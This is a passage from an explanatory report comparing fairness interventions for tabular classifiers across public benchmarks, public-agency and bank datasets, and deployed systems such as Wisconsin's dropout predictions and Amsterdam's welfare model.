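The gap is the larger of the differences in recall and in false positive rate between any two groups. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the group thresholds, step 4 solves this problem:

minimise error(t₁, t₂, …) subject to gap(t₁, t₂, …) ≤ r

Unprocessing is the same problem with no limit on the gap.

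Suppose an ordinary model is 81% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and a fairness-trained model is 78% accurate with a gap of 5. Neither beats the other on both measures. Unprocessing might raise the fairness-trained model's accuracy to 80% and its gap to 18 points. The ordinary model is more accurate when neither model's gap is constrained, so the procedure picks it. Cruz and Hardt hypothesize that this model will also be at least 78% accurate after its thresholds are adjusted to limit the gap to 5 points.

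They tested this with 11,000 models on six datasets. Four kinds of base model and five fairness methods gave 20 pairings, counting the base models on their own. They tried 50 random choices of settings for each pairing, making 1,000 models per test. The 11 tests were the five folktables tasks with four racial groups, the same tasks with only Black and white people, and a survey of medical care. In all 11, the curve from the single most accurate model matched or beat every other model, within 95% confidence intervals.

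In Cruz and Hardt's results, the most accurate model always used boosted trees, but on three of the five main census tasks a fairness method had also helped to train it. Even in these results, fairness methods can therefore be useful for producing more accurate scores. One possible reason is extra computation, since exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

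The result has theoretical support. Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the best probabilities that can be calculated from the features, thresholds on those scores come close to the best possible accuracy under equalized odds. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) makes the same point and cites artificial cases in which post-processing does worse than in-processing. Cruz and Hardt found no such case in real data. But the census tables have at least 600,000 rows, which makes good scores easier to learn. The medical survey has only 49,075 rows, and its confidence intervals were wide, so a match between methods is weaker evidence there.

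### Do the two results conflict?

| | *Bias Begins with Data* | Cruz and Hardt |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 44, with 118 to 3.2 million rows | 6, with 49,000 to 2.3 million rows |
| Model that post-processing adjusts | Logistic regression | The most accurate of 1,000 |
| Settings tried for each rival method | One | 50 per pairing |
| Performance measure | Balanced accuracy and F1 | Accuracy |
| Fairness measure | Gaps in recall and in selection rate | Larger of the gaps in recall and false positive rate |
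| Groups | Two | Two, three or four |
| What each method contributes | One point per split | Many points; a full curve for post-processing |

The last row may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose one method has 78% accuracy and a fairness gap of 2 points, and another has 80% accuracy and a gap of 5 points. Both could lie on the same Pareto frontier, but the first would rank higher on fairness and the second on accuracy. If the methods fall at different points on each dataset's frontier, their ranks will be unstable even when neither method is better.

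Learning fair representations, which both studies tested, fits this explanation. It tended to rank well in FairGround. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments it also achieved small gaps, but its models lost so much accuracy that none came near the post-processing curve.

The two studies may not even have tested the same post-processing method. *Bias Begins with Data* refers to group-specific thresholds in its text, but a results table lists "CalibratedEqOdds", a different method that tries to narrow gaps in error rates while keeping the scores meaningful as probabilities. *Where to Intervene?* found that method the least consistent of the three post-processing methods it tested. If FairGround used the calibrated version, its results are weak evidence about the thresholds that Cruz and Hardt recommend.

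The base model also matters. Thresholds set how many people are selected from each group, but they can't correct a model that ranks people badly within a group. None of Cruz and Hardt's models built on logistic regression reached the region of high accuracy and small gaps that the paper examined in detail. FairGround applied its post-processing methods to logistic regression, but its in-processing methods weren't all limited to that model, so some of the differences in rank may come from the base models.

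Even the choice of accuracy measure can reverse a result. If scores are accurate probabilities, ordinary accuracy is highest with a cut-off of 50%, while balanced accuracy is highest with a cut-off at the base rate, which is about 24% on Adult. A fairness method that selects more women with scores between 24% and 50% will therefore lower ordinary accuracy and raise balanced accuracy.

These differences make the two results compatible, but they don't prove that Cruz and Hardt's procedure would have won in FairGround. Neither study tested tuned boosted trees with adjustable thresholds on all 136 combinations. The procedure could fail on small tables, such as FairGround's dataset of 118 people who took promotion exams, because the scores and thresholds would be unreliable. Cruz and Hardt also tested only equalized odds, so their experiments don't show which method is best for demographic parity.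 Neither study included HSIC, which penalizes statistical dependence between predictions and the sensitive attribute. HSIC had the best trade-off among the in-processing methods Han and colleagues compared in 45,079 runs.

An organisation that doesn't know people's race, or may not use it in decisions, can't apply the winning procedure, because post-processing usually requires the sensitive attribute at prediction time (*Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, 2024). Cruz and Hardt's results suggest two fallbacks, exponentiated gradient, which needs race only during training, and FairGBM, which adds fairness constraints to boosted trees. These had the best trade-offs among the pre-processing and in-processing methods, and neither was consistently ahead of the other.

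Defrance and colleagues used Cruz and Hardt's own software to set group-specific thresholds. They found that the procedure did well on yes-or-no predictions but poorly when they evaluated scores.

Cruz and Hardt's procedure is therefore the baseline other methods need to beat when the tabular dataset is large, the aim is equalized odds, and the organisation knows each person's group. FairGround gives good reason to doubt that any method, run once with fixed settings, will come first on every benchmark.

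### Why no method is likely to win on every measure

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, from January 2026, proves an equation that connects several fairness measures to accuracy. It applies to scores that are calibrated overall, meaning that 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the positive label, and so on for every score. Two kinds of gap can remain. People with the same outcome may get different average scores depending on their group, and people with the same score may have different outcomes depending on their group. After weighting each gap by how many people it affects and how mixed the groups are among them, the equation is:

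gaps given the outcome + gaps given the score = mean squared error × (group's share of positives − group's share of negatives)

The right-hand side is the "total unfairness budget". A more accurate model has a smaller budget, but no model can change the difference in shares, because it comes from the data.

The equation also covers yes-or-no predictions. Everyone selected gets the model's overall precision as a score, and everyone else gets the share of unselected people who turn out to be positive. The left-hand side then has four parts. In the invented example from the start of this report, the model first selected 30 people from Group 1 and 10 from Group 2. New thresholds changed this to 26 and 14, which made recall 70% in both groups. Group 1 contains 75% of the positives and 43.75% of the negatives, a difference of 0.3125. The table gives each part in thousandths, and a positive number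 means the rate is higher in Group 1.

| Part of the budget | Original model | After equalising recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in recall | 5.2 | 0 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| Gap in precision | 7.5 | 14.0 |
| Gap in positives among the unselected | 8.1 | 17.3 |
| Total | 26.4 | 30.5 |

Equal opportunity now holds, but the two gaps given the score have roughly doubled. The total grew by about 16% because the mean squared error rose from 0.084 to 0.098. A benchmark that measured only recall would show a complete success.

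The paper's experiments found the same pattern on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing. Methods from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase the other and to reduce accuracy, which enlarged the budget. Narrowing the gap on one individual measure did not always widen it on another. On some datasets, a penalty on the gap among people with the positive label also narrowed the gap among those with the negative label. On COMPAS, the penalty reversed the second gap, so the other group was now at a disadvantage.

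The budget is a net figure, so two large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, and a small total doesn't guarantee that either group is treated well. The equation also leaves out demographic parity. Still, the equation is a reason to start with the most accurate scores available, as Cruz and Hardt do, since accuracy is the only part of the budget that a better model can change.

### Further tests

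*Where to Intervene?*, from July 2026, compared eight methods on models trained with private synthetic data. These are artificial records that imitate a real table, with enough random noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect them. The researchers generated such data from Adult, COMPAS, census income records for Utah and an artificial dataset, at 12 levels of privacy, and tested the resulting models on real held-out records. (For the artificial dataset, these were held-out originals.)

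They scored each method by its distance from a perfect model with no gap:

distance = √(½ × (1 − performance)² + ½ × gap²)

Performance is accuracy or F1, and the gap is the difference in recall or selection rates. The best post-processing method came closer to the ideal than the best pre-processing method in 72.8% of 11,088 paired comparisons, and closer than the best in-processing method in 79.2%. The average advantages were small, at about 0.02 and 0.03 respectively. Grid search tended to rank well in FairGround, but here it barely differed from using no fairness method.

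Post-processing may have had an advantage here, because the researchers tuned it on real records while the other methods learned from synthetic ones. But it still led when they tuned it on privacy-protected records instead. They kept most settings near their defaults, but tuning the in-processing methods further didn't change the overall conclusion. These results support Cruz and Hardt in a different setting, though they cover only four datasets with two groups in each.

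The fairness methods in the benchmark also improved some measures but not all. Compared with training on synthetic data alone, adding a fairness method narrowed the recall gap in 72.6% of cases and the selection-rate gap in 74.4%. It narrowed the difference in accuracy between groups in only 40.0% of cases, and on average that difference grew by two percentage points.

Combining two methods doesn't seem to produce one that wins on every benchmark. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tested this by training models with an in-processing method until the fairness gap fell below a set level, then applying post-processing. On ACSIncome and a dataset of Brazilian school exams, the combination usually performed between the two methods used alone.

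A small European comparison shows how much one method's results can vary. Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, ran the meta-algorithm from FairGround on Adult, COMPAS and Student Performance, a table of 649 pupils at two Portuguese schools. They gradually tightened a demographic parity constraint, from none to exact equality:

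- On Adult by sex, the gaps generally narrowed. Accuracy fell as soon as the constraint applied and then hardly changed.
- On COMPAS by sex, the gaps widened over much of the range and narrowed only under the strictest constraints, when accuracy fell sharply.
- On Student Performance by sex, the unconstrained model was already almost fair in selection rates and recall, and no constraint improved on it.
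- On Student Performance by age, even the weakest constraint removed most of a large gap in selection rates.

The Adult result is less typical than it looks because the unconstrained model started with very small gaps, unlike the 16.7-point gap that Han and colleagues measured. Adding the constraint raised the model's F1 score but lowered its accuracy, so the unconstrained model may have selected very few people, which keeps selection-rate gaps small. The age result is also hard to interpret because pupils aged 18 or over have often failed an earlier year. Legast and colleagues question whether age should count as a sensitive attribute when past failure is a normal basis for predicting exam results.

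## Do benchmark results hold on problems taken from real organisations?

Most of the comparisons so far are between public datasets. Running the same fairness methods on an organisation's own problem is a harder test of external validity, which is how far results hold outside the data on which researchers found them. Few researchers can run this test, because organisations rarely share their records. Two groups with access to such records also ran their tests on DonorsChoose, and one of them used Adult as well.

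### Four problems, one procedure

Besides DonorsChoose, Lamba and colleagues studied problems at the three public agencies whose records they couldn't publish. Johnson County's mental health outreach was for people who had left jail within the past three years. San Jose has more than 4,500 properties with three or more homes, but too few inspectors to visit them all each year. In El Salvador, between 15% and 29% of pupils didn't return to school each year from 2010 to 2016, and the education ministry couldn't afford to support every pupil at risk.

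| | Jail and mental health | Housing inspection | School dropout | DonorsChoose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Booked into jail within 12 months | Violation within a year | Doesn't return next school year | Not fully funded within four months |
| Records | 61,192 people | 4,593 properties | 801,242 pupils | 210,310 projects |
| Features | 3,465 | 1,657 | 220 | 319 |
| Base rate | 12% | 43% | 25% | 24% |
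| Places (k) | 500 | 500 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Groups compared | White and non-white people | Higher- and lower-income areas | Pupils well above the usual age for their grade, and others | Highest-poverty schools and others |

The three agencies' budgets determined k, but the researchers had to make up a value for DonorsChoose. They split all the records by date, trained models on one period, used results from the next to choose a model and set the number of places for each group, and tested on a later period. When they chose models for precision at k alone, recall was 30% to 100% higher in one group than in the other on all four problems.

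They then tried to close these gaps. For pre-processing, they deleted the sensitive attribute, or resampled the training data by duplicating or removing rows until the groups (or the labels within each group) were more balanced. For in-processing, they used a method by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and co-authors that constrains the groups' false negative rates to be almost equal during training. This also makes recall almost equal, because recall is one minus the false negative rate. For post-processing, they used a separate threshold for each group.

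| Method | Jail and mental health | Housing inspection | School dropout | DonorsChoose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the attribute | Gap slightly wider | No effect | Gap narrower, some precision lost | Gap narrower |
| Resample the training data | No version closed the gap | No version closed the gap | Many versions narrowed it | Many versions narrowed it |
| Train with a constraint | Gap slightly narrower | Gap slightly narrower | Gap clearly wider | Gap slightly narrower |
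| Group-specific thresholds | Gap closed or much narrower | Gap closed or much narrower | Gap closed or much narrower | Gap closed or much narrower |

Only setting a separate threshold for each group worked on every dataset, with almost no loss of precision. "Composite" models, which use a different model for each group, did about as well, but Lamba and colleagues had combined them using the same kind of thresholds. A composite with a single threshold for everyone was no fairer or more precise than the original model. On housing, the smallest dataset, training each group's model only on that group's records lowered precision and reversed the direction of the gap between groups.

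The thresholds succeed partly by design. They give each group as many places as it needs to equalise recall in one period, so recall must be equal in that period. The experiment tests whether recall stays equal in later periods and how much the thresholds reduce precision.

### Why a constraint at 0.5 fails on a short list

A model trained with Zafar's method has to satisfy the fairness constraint at its usual cut-off, a score of about 0.5. An agency with 500 places takes the 500 highest scores instead, and the lowest of these could be well above or below 0.5.

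Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who will return to jail, and the trained model gives 60 of them in each group a score above 0.5. Recall at that cut-off is 60% in both groups, so the constraint holds. But the agency has room to help only people who score above 0.8. If 30 people in the first group and 10 in the second score that high, recall at the 0.8 cut-off is 30% in the first group and 10% in the second. Training did not prevent this gap because the constraint applied only at the 0.5 cut-off.

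*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, a companion paper by Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, shows the same failure on the jail data. Recall was no more balanced in the top 500 from a model trained with the constraint than in the top 500 from an ordinary model.

Classifiers that give only yes-or-no answers don't solve the problem. Lamba and colleagues tried drawing k cases at random from the positive predictions of Fairlearn's method, but this lowered precision considerably because a borderline case was as likely to be chosen as a near-certain one.

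Training a model to select exactly k people is also hard. Training usually improves a model through many small adjustments, but the intermediate models between one that selects exactly k people and another may select more or fewer. Lamba and colleagues knew of no in-processing method that handled this, and they present their result as a mismatch between method and problem, not as a criticism of Zafar's method. Many experiments on Adult count yes-or-no predictions at a threshold of 0.5. A benchmark that does this would not reveal the mismatch, and the method could rank highly on it.

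### Would DonorsChoose have predicted the rest?

A researcher who had only the DonorsChoose results would have recommended group-specific thresholds, and the three agencies' data would have supported that advice. The researcher would also have correctly expected little from training with a constraint, though nothing in those results indicated that such training would make the gap in El Salvador worse.

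The DonorsChoose results for pre-processing would have been a misleading guide to some of the other problems. Deleting the protected attribute (poverty, on DonorsChoose) and resampling the data both narrowed the gap on DonorsChoose and helped in El Salvador. But neither worked in San Jose, and deleting race made the model slightly less fair in Johnson County.

Lamba and colleagues suggest that the two techniques may work the same way, by reducing how much the model relies on group membership. On DonorsChoose, four of the six resampling strategies narrowed the gap, and all four gave both groups the same share of positive labels. If that explanation is right, the techniques should help when a model relies heavily on the group column and do little when other columns carry the same information. The jail data had 3,465 features, including police contacts and past bookings, which could easily reflect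 race. The DonorsChoose features covered the request, donations, past funding rates and the project description, and may have revealed less about a school's poverty.

In a third approach, the researchers trained many ordinary models and chose a fairer one. This closed the gap on DonorsChoose but lost nearly half the precision. In Johnson County it also lost a lot of precision, and recall was still 27% higher in one group. In San Jose it didn't reduce the gap at all.

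DonorsChoose was therefore a good guide to the method that worked best, but a poor one to most of the others. Even the agreement on the best method is narrow in scope, because the same team prepared all four problems in the same way and all four involve sharing out a limited service. It doesn't show that a random split of Adult, scored at a 0.5 cut-off, would have led to the same recommendation.

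### How much precision does equal recall cost?

Rodolfa and colleagues measured how the thresholds affected precision at k over five to ten test periods per problem. Precision never changed by more than one percentage point, and none of the differences was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). With so few periods, a significance test could miss a real loss, so the small size of the differences is better evidence than the p-values. In a first experiment on the jail data, adjusting the whole set of models lowered precision by 0.06 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87.

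This drop is much smaller than the 2.5-point drop in accuracy from using group-specific thresholds in Ding and colleagues' national census model. But Ding and colleagues were aiming for demographic parity, not equal recall, and they classified everyone in the table instead of choosing a short list.

The change in precision depends on how many places move between groups and who loses or gains them:

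change in precision = (places moved / k) × (share of true positives among people added − share among people dropped)

In the invented example from the start of this report, four of 40 places moved, and precision fell by 4/40 × (75% − 25%), or five points. If 50 of 500 places move, and the shares are 55% among those dropped and 50% among those added, precision falls by half a point.

Rodolfa and colleagues propose two reasons why the real problems resemble the second case. When an organisation has few places and many people need help, it sets a high cut-off, and many people just below it need help, as do many just above it. The people who gain places when the thresholds change are then almost as likely to need help as those who lose them. The models may also have predicted about equally well for both groups, so the thresholds didn't have to move far.

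They offer these as hypotheses, and their own test gives the first one little support. If short lists keep the loss of precision small, the loss should grow as the list gets longer. They varied the number of places in the jail problem and found almost identical precision with and without the adjustment at every length they tried. The longest list may still have been too short to show a difference.

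They also tested whether recall is harder to balance when a group is small. Hispanic people made up about 11% of the jail data, which they resampled to vary that share from 5% to 38%. Composite models balanced recall poorly when the share was low and matched the simpler method only above 20%. This is probably because choosing the best model for a small group leads to overestimating how well it will do later, so the group gets too few places. Applying thresholds to one shared model avoids much of this problem.

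### A bank's fraud records

*Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* compares a private dataset with three public ones, including Adult. Its lead author, André Cruz, later worked with Hardt on unprocessing. In this paper, he and four colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, left the training methods unchanged and searched for better hyperparameters, the choices a developer makes before training, such as the type of model or the depth of its trees.

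The private data contain more than 500,000 online applications to open an account at a European bank, made over six months. About 1% were fraudulent. Fraudsters use stolen or invented identities to open accounts and quickly run up debts on the accounts' credit lines. A positive prediction means refusal, so a false positive is an honest person who can't open an account. The bank accepted a false positive rate of at most 5%, and within that limit the researchers tried to catch as much fraud as possible. They measured fairness by dividing the lowest false positive rate of any age group by the highest, so 1 means the rates are equal.

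Their search starts with many random combinations of hyperparameters, trains each on a small part of the data, discards about two-thirds and gives the rest more data. An ordinary search keeps the models with the best performance, while theirs keeps those with the highest weighted score:

score = α × performance + (1 − α) × fairness

The weight α adjusts automatically. If the models found so far perform well but treat groups unequally, α falls and fairness counts for more.

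The table compares test results, averaged over 15 runs, for an ordinary search and the fairness-aware version. For Adult and DonorsChoose, the fairness figure is the ratio of the groups' recalls, because a positive prediction in those datasets means receiving help. For COMPAS and the bank, it is the ratio of the groups' false positive rates.

| Data | Performance measure | Performance: ordinary search | Performance: fairness-aware | Fairness: ordinary search | Fairness: fairness-aware |
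|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud | Recall | 68.4% | 64.0% | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| DonorsChoose | Precision at 1,000 | 53.6% | 50.7% | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Adult, low income as positive | Precision | 99.0% | 91.6% | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| COMPAS | Precision | 73.6% | 70.1% | 0.51 | 0.90 |

In every row, fairness improves greatly for a modest loss of performance. Cruz and colleagues estimate that the fairness-aware models would approve 411 more honest older applicants at the bank each month. But results on the public datasets overstate how fair the models found by the search would be at the bank. Models reach fairness ratios of 0.87 to 0.91 on the public datasets, while honest applicants in the bank's worst-treated age group would still be about 35% more likely to be refused than those in the best-treated one.

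Relying on Adult would also have led the bank to the wrong kind of model. At the bank, LightGBM, a fast version of boosted trees, beat nearly everything else on the combination of fraud recall and fairness. On Adult, neural networks and single decision trees arguably offered the best combinations of performance and fairness. Exponentiated gradient produced a distinct cluster of models on Adult, with combinations that no other model type had reached, but it contributed just one model to the Pareto frontier at the bank. Random forests, however, did worse than LightGBM on both datasets.

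Benchmark results can be fragile. *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, an earlier version of the study, set the false positive limit on COMPAS at 2% instead of 10%. The chosen models had a fairness ratio of 0.97 on the validation data but 0.42 on the test data. The researchers attributed the drop to the small dataset and the strict limit, which together leave very few false positives to compare.

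Precision on the reversed Adult task starts at 99% because the task is easy. The model has to find only half of the people with low incomes. Such people make up about 76% of the table, so choosing at random would already give a precision of about 76%. The model can also leave out anyone whose income is hard to guess, so almost any reasonable model will make few mistakes.

The same arithmetic helps to explain the unfairness. Women in Adult are much more likely than men to have low incomes, so a model that selects the most likely cases will tend to choose women. If women are the favoured group, a recall ratio of 0.54 and an overall recall of 50% imply that the model finds about 70% of the low-income women and 38% of the low-income men. To equalise recall, it has to select more men, whose incomes are harder to predict.

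The fall from 99.0% to 91.6% also removed about a third of the model's advantage over random choice, which is easy to miss because the starting figure is so high. On DonorsChoose, the loss was about a tenth of the model's advantage over random choice, if projects failed as often as in Lamba and colleagues' data.

### Why do two studies of DonorsChoose disagree?

Two research groups tried to make DonorsChoose predictions fairer by choosing among ordinary models. Precision fell by nearly half in Lamba and colleagues' study and by about three points in Cruz and colleagues' study. Both groups predicted which projects would go unfunded, limited selection to 1,000 projects and compared recall by school poverty, so the difference must come from how they searched for, tested or chose models.

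| | Lamba and colleagues | Cruz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models tried | 62 fixed combinations of type and settings | 143 random combinations in a full search |
| Types of model | Random forest, AdaBoost, decision tree, logistic regression | LightGBM, random forest, decision tree, logistic regression, neural network |
| Test data | A series of later periods | One held-out set, with the search repeated 15 times |
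| Rule for choosing | Highest precision within a limit on the gap, or smallest gap within a limit on lost precision | Highest weighted score |
| Fairness reached | Equal recall, on average | Lower recall about 87% of the higher |

The rule for choosing models probably explains much of the disagreement. The models that Lamba and colleagues picked for precision alone had a precision of about twice the 24% base rate. Losing nearly half of that leaves precision not far above 24%, the level expected from choosing projects at random. Random choice also gives every group the same recall on average, so a rule that requires equal recall can select a model that has learned very little.

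Scoring models on a weighted average of precision and fairness makes the search less likely to choose a nearly random model just because it is fair. With equal weights, a model with 51% precision and a fairness ratio of 0.87 scores 0.69. A nearly random model with 27% precision and a perfect ratio of 1 scores 0.64, so the search keeps the first.

The wider search would have helped too, since more models mean more chances of finding one that is both precise and fair. Lamba and colleagues warn that their trade-off depends heavily on which models they included. Several later periods are also a harder test than one held-out set, because a model that was fair in one quarter may not be fair in the next. Even on a single test set, the fairness of Cruz and colleagues' models fell to 0.87, from 0.98 on the validation data.

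The fairness figures aren't quite comparable either. Cruz and colleagues always divide the lower recall by the higher, so any imbalance lowers a model's score. Lamba and colleagues average a ratio that can be above or below 1, so a model that favours poorer schools in one period and richer schools in the next can look balanced.

Running both rules on the same set of trained models would show how much each difference matters. Until someone does, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much performance is lost by making a model fairer on DonorsChoose. The dispute matters little in practice to an organisation that knows each school's poverty level, because group-specific thresholds closed the gap with a smaller loss of performance than either approach.

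### Can a public dataset stand in for a private one?

*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Bank Account Fraud suite, six datasets of a million applications each, meant to give other researchers something close to a bank's records. The team added random noise to real account applications and trained a generative model to produce similar artificial ones. One dataset imitates the original data, and the other five add particular kinds of bias. Each covers eight months, and the researchers trained models on the first six months and tested them on the last two.

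The imitation data seems to have the same basic problem as the private records. The best-performing models had a fairness ratio of about 0.3, similar to the 0.35 that Cruz and colleagues found on those records. Honest applicants over 50 were more than three times as likely as younger ones to be flagged as fraudsters.

The researchers also trained the same 100 versions of LightGBM on all six datasets. Making fraud about five times as common in one age group as in the other, instead of twice as common, left fairness about the same. But the five models that caught the most fraud on the basic dataset weren't necessarily the best on the others, especially where the bias changed between the training and test months. So even if a benchmark is built from a bank's own records, the best model on it may not be the best for the same bank a few months later, if fraudsters change their behaviour. None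 of these models had a fairness adjustment, so the experiment can't show whether the ranking of fairness methods would change as well.

*Fair for a few* (2025) has since used the basic dataset to look for weaknesses in existing fairness methods when both the positive label and one of the groups are rare. Adult can't provide this test because its positive label isn't rare.

The suite has selective labels because it includes only applicants who passed an initial check, though Jesus and colleagues say this check was minimal. They chose the features partly by how much LightGBM relied on them, which could favour LightGBM in later comparisons.

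*Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (Kim, Schambach and colleagues, 2026), from the business software company SAP, makes a much broader comparison, between 557 company prediction tasks in areas such as sales, manufacturing and supply chains and 276 public ones. The company tables contained far more text, codes and ID numbers, and their columns were more repetitive. Their labels often had many possible values, some rare, and the data changed more between training and testing. Adult, with its two possible labels and tidy categories, looks much more like the public tasks.

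The researchers then ran seven prediction systems on the SAP tasks and on 260 of the public ones, and the rankings differed markedly. Some of the newest systems did very well on the public tasks but worse than a random forest with default settings on the SAP tasks. AutoGluon, which automatically prepares data and combines several models, kept roughly the same rank on both. ConTextTab, which SAP researchers had designed to read text in tables, did well on the SAP tasks and slightly less well on the public ones. An outside test would be useful, because Schambach helped to create ConTextTab and all the company tasks came from SAP.

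Kim and colleagues didn't test any fairness methods. Their result still matters for fairness research because most fairness methods build on an ordinary model, and the best trade-offs in Cruz and Hardt's experiments came from the most accurate one. If a public benchmark leads a company to choose the wrong model for its data, the fairness method will be building on a worse model. The size of the effect is uncertain because every system used default data preparation, and a company would normally design features for its own problem.

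### What happens when organisations use predictions?

Even the jail and bank results come from past records. San Jose ran a four-month field trial in 2017 that confirmed its model could predict violations, but Lamba and colleagues don't report whether the fairness adjustment worked there.

The longest record of a system in use comes from Wisconsin, where the state education department began predicting in 2012 which pupils would fail to finish high school on time. Schools received a score and a risk category for each pupil before ninth grade. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) compared the predictions for about 215,000 pupils with their outcomes. About 97% of those in the low-risk category graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and under 70% at high risk. The AUC was 0.80, which is useful but lower than the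 0.86 the system's developers had estimated.

To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils whose scores were very close to a category boundary. Pupils just either side of the high-risk boundary are nearly alike, but only one group gets the high-risk label, so a difference in graduation rates can be attributed to the label. Being labelled high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6, so the true effect could be substantial or zero.

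Earlier randomised trials of similar systems were also discouraging. In one, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades.

How schools used the scores may be part of the problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that Wisconsin gave schools no set instructions for acting on a prediction and didn't systematically record what help pupils received. We therefore can't tell whether the help was ineffective or many pupils never got any.

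The fairness results depend on how one measures accuracy. The scores generally underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, but less so for non-White pupils, and in that sense were more accurate for them. But among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore reach White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally likely to drop out. Perdomo and colleagues recommend correcting the scores, but they don't know whether the error widened the gap in graduation. If the high-risk label did little for anyone, changing the order would do little too.

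They also question whether the state needed individual scores. Ten per cent of Wisconsin's dropouts came from five schools, and within a school, the available information about individual pupils added little. They argue that choosing pupils by school and district would have raised graduation as much as the individual scores did, assuming that help works equally well for anyone who isn't already very likely to graduate. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a US news organisation, that this would also be "much more actionable". The finding depends on how segregated Wisconsin's schools are, and the researchers caution against applying it to places like New York City. Comparing fairness methods on individual scores could not have revealed the finding, because every method compared would use such scores.

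Amsterdam's experience is closer to a direct test of whether a fairness correction still works in practice. The city built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Early tests found ethnic bias, and the city corrected the model before using it. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

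The City of Amsterdam reported in the Dutch government's register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than staff at identifying which applications to investigate. In the live pilot, however, the system was still biased and no more effective than the caseworkers, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. A summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund adds that the remaining biases included one against women.

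One failed pilot can't show how often such corrections don't work. Amsterdam had followed most of the usual advice, including consulting outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, but its tests on past records still gave the wrong answer. The city had said it would decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents, and officials ended the project.
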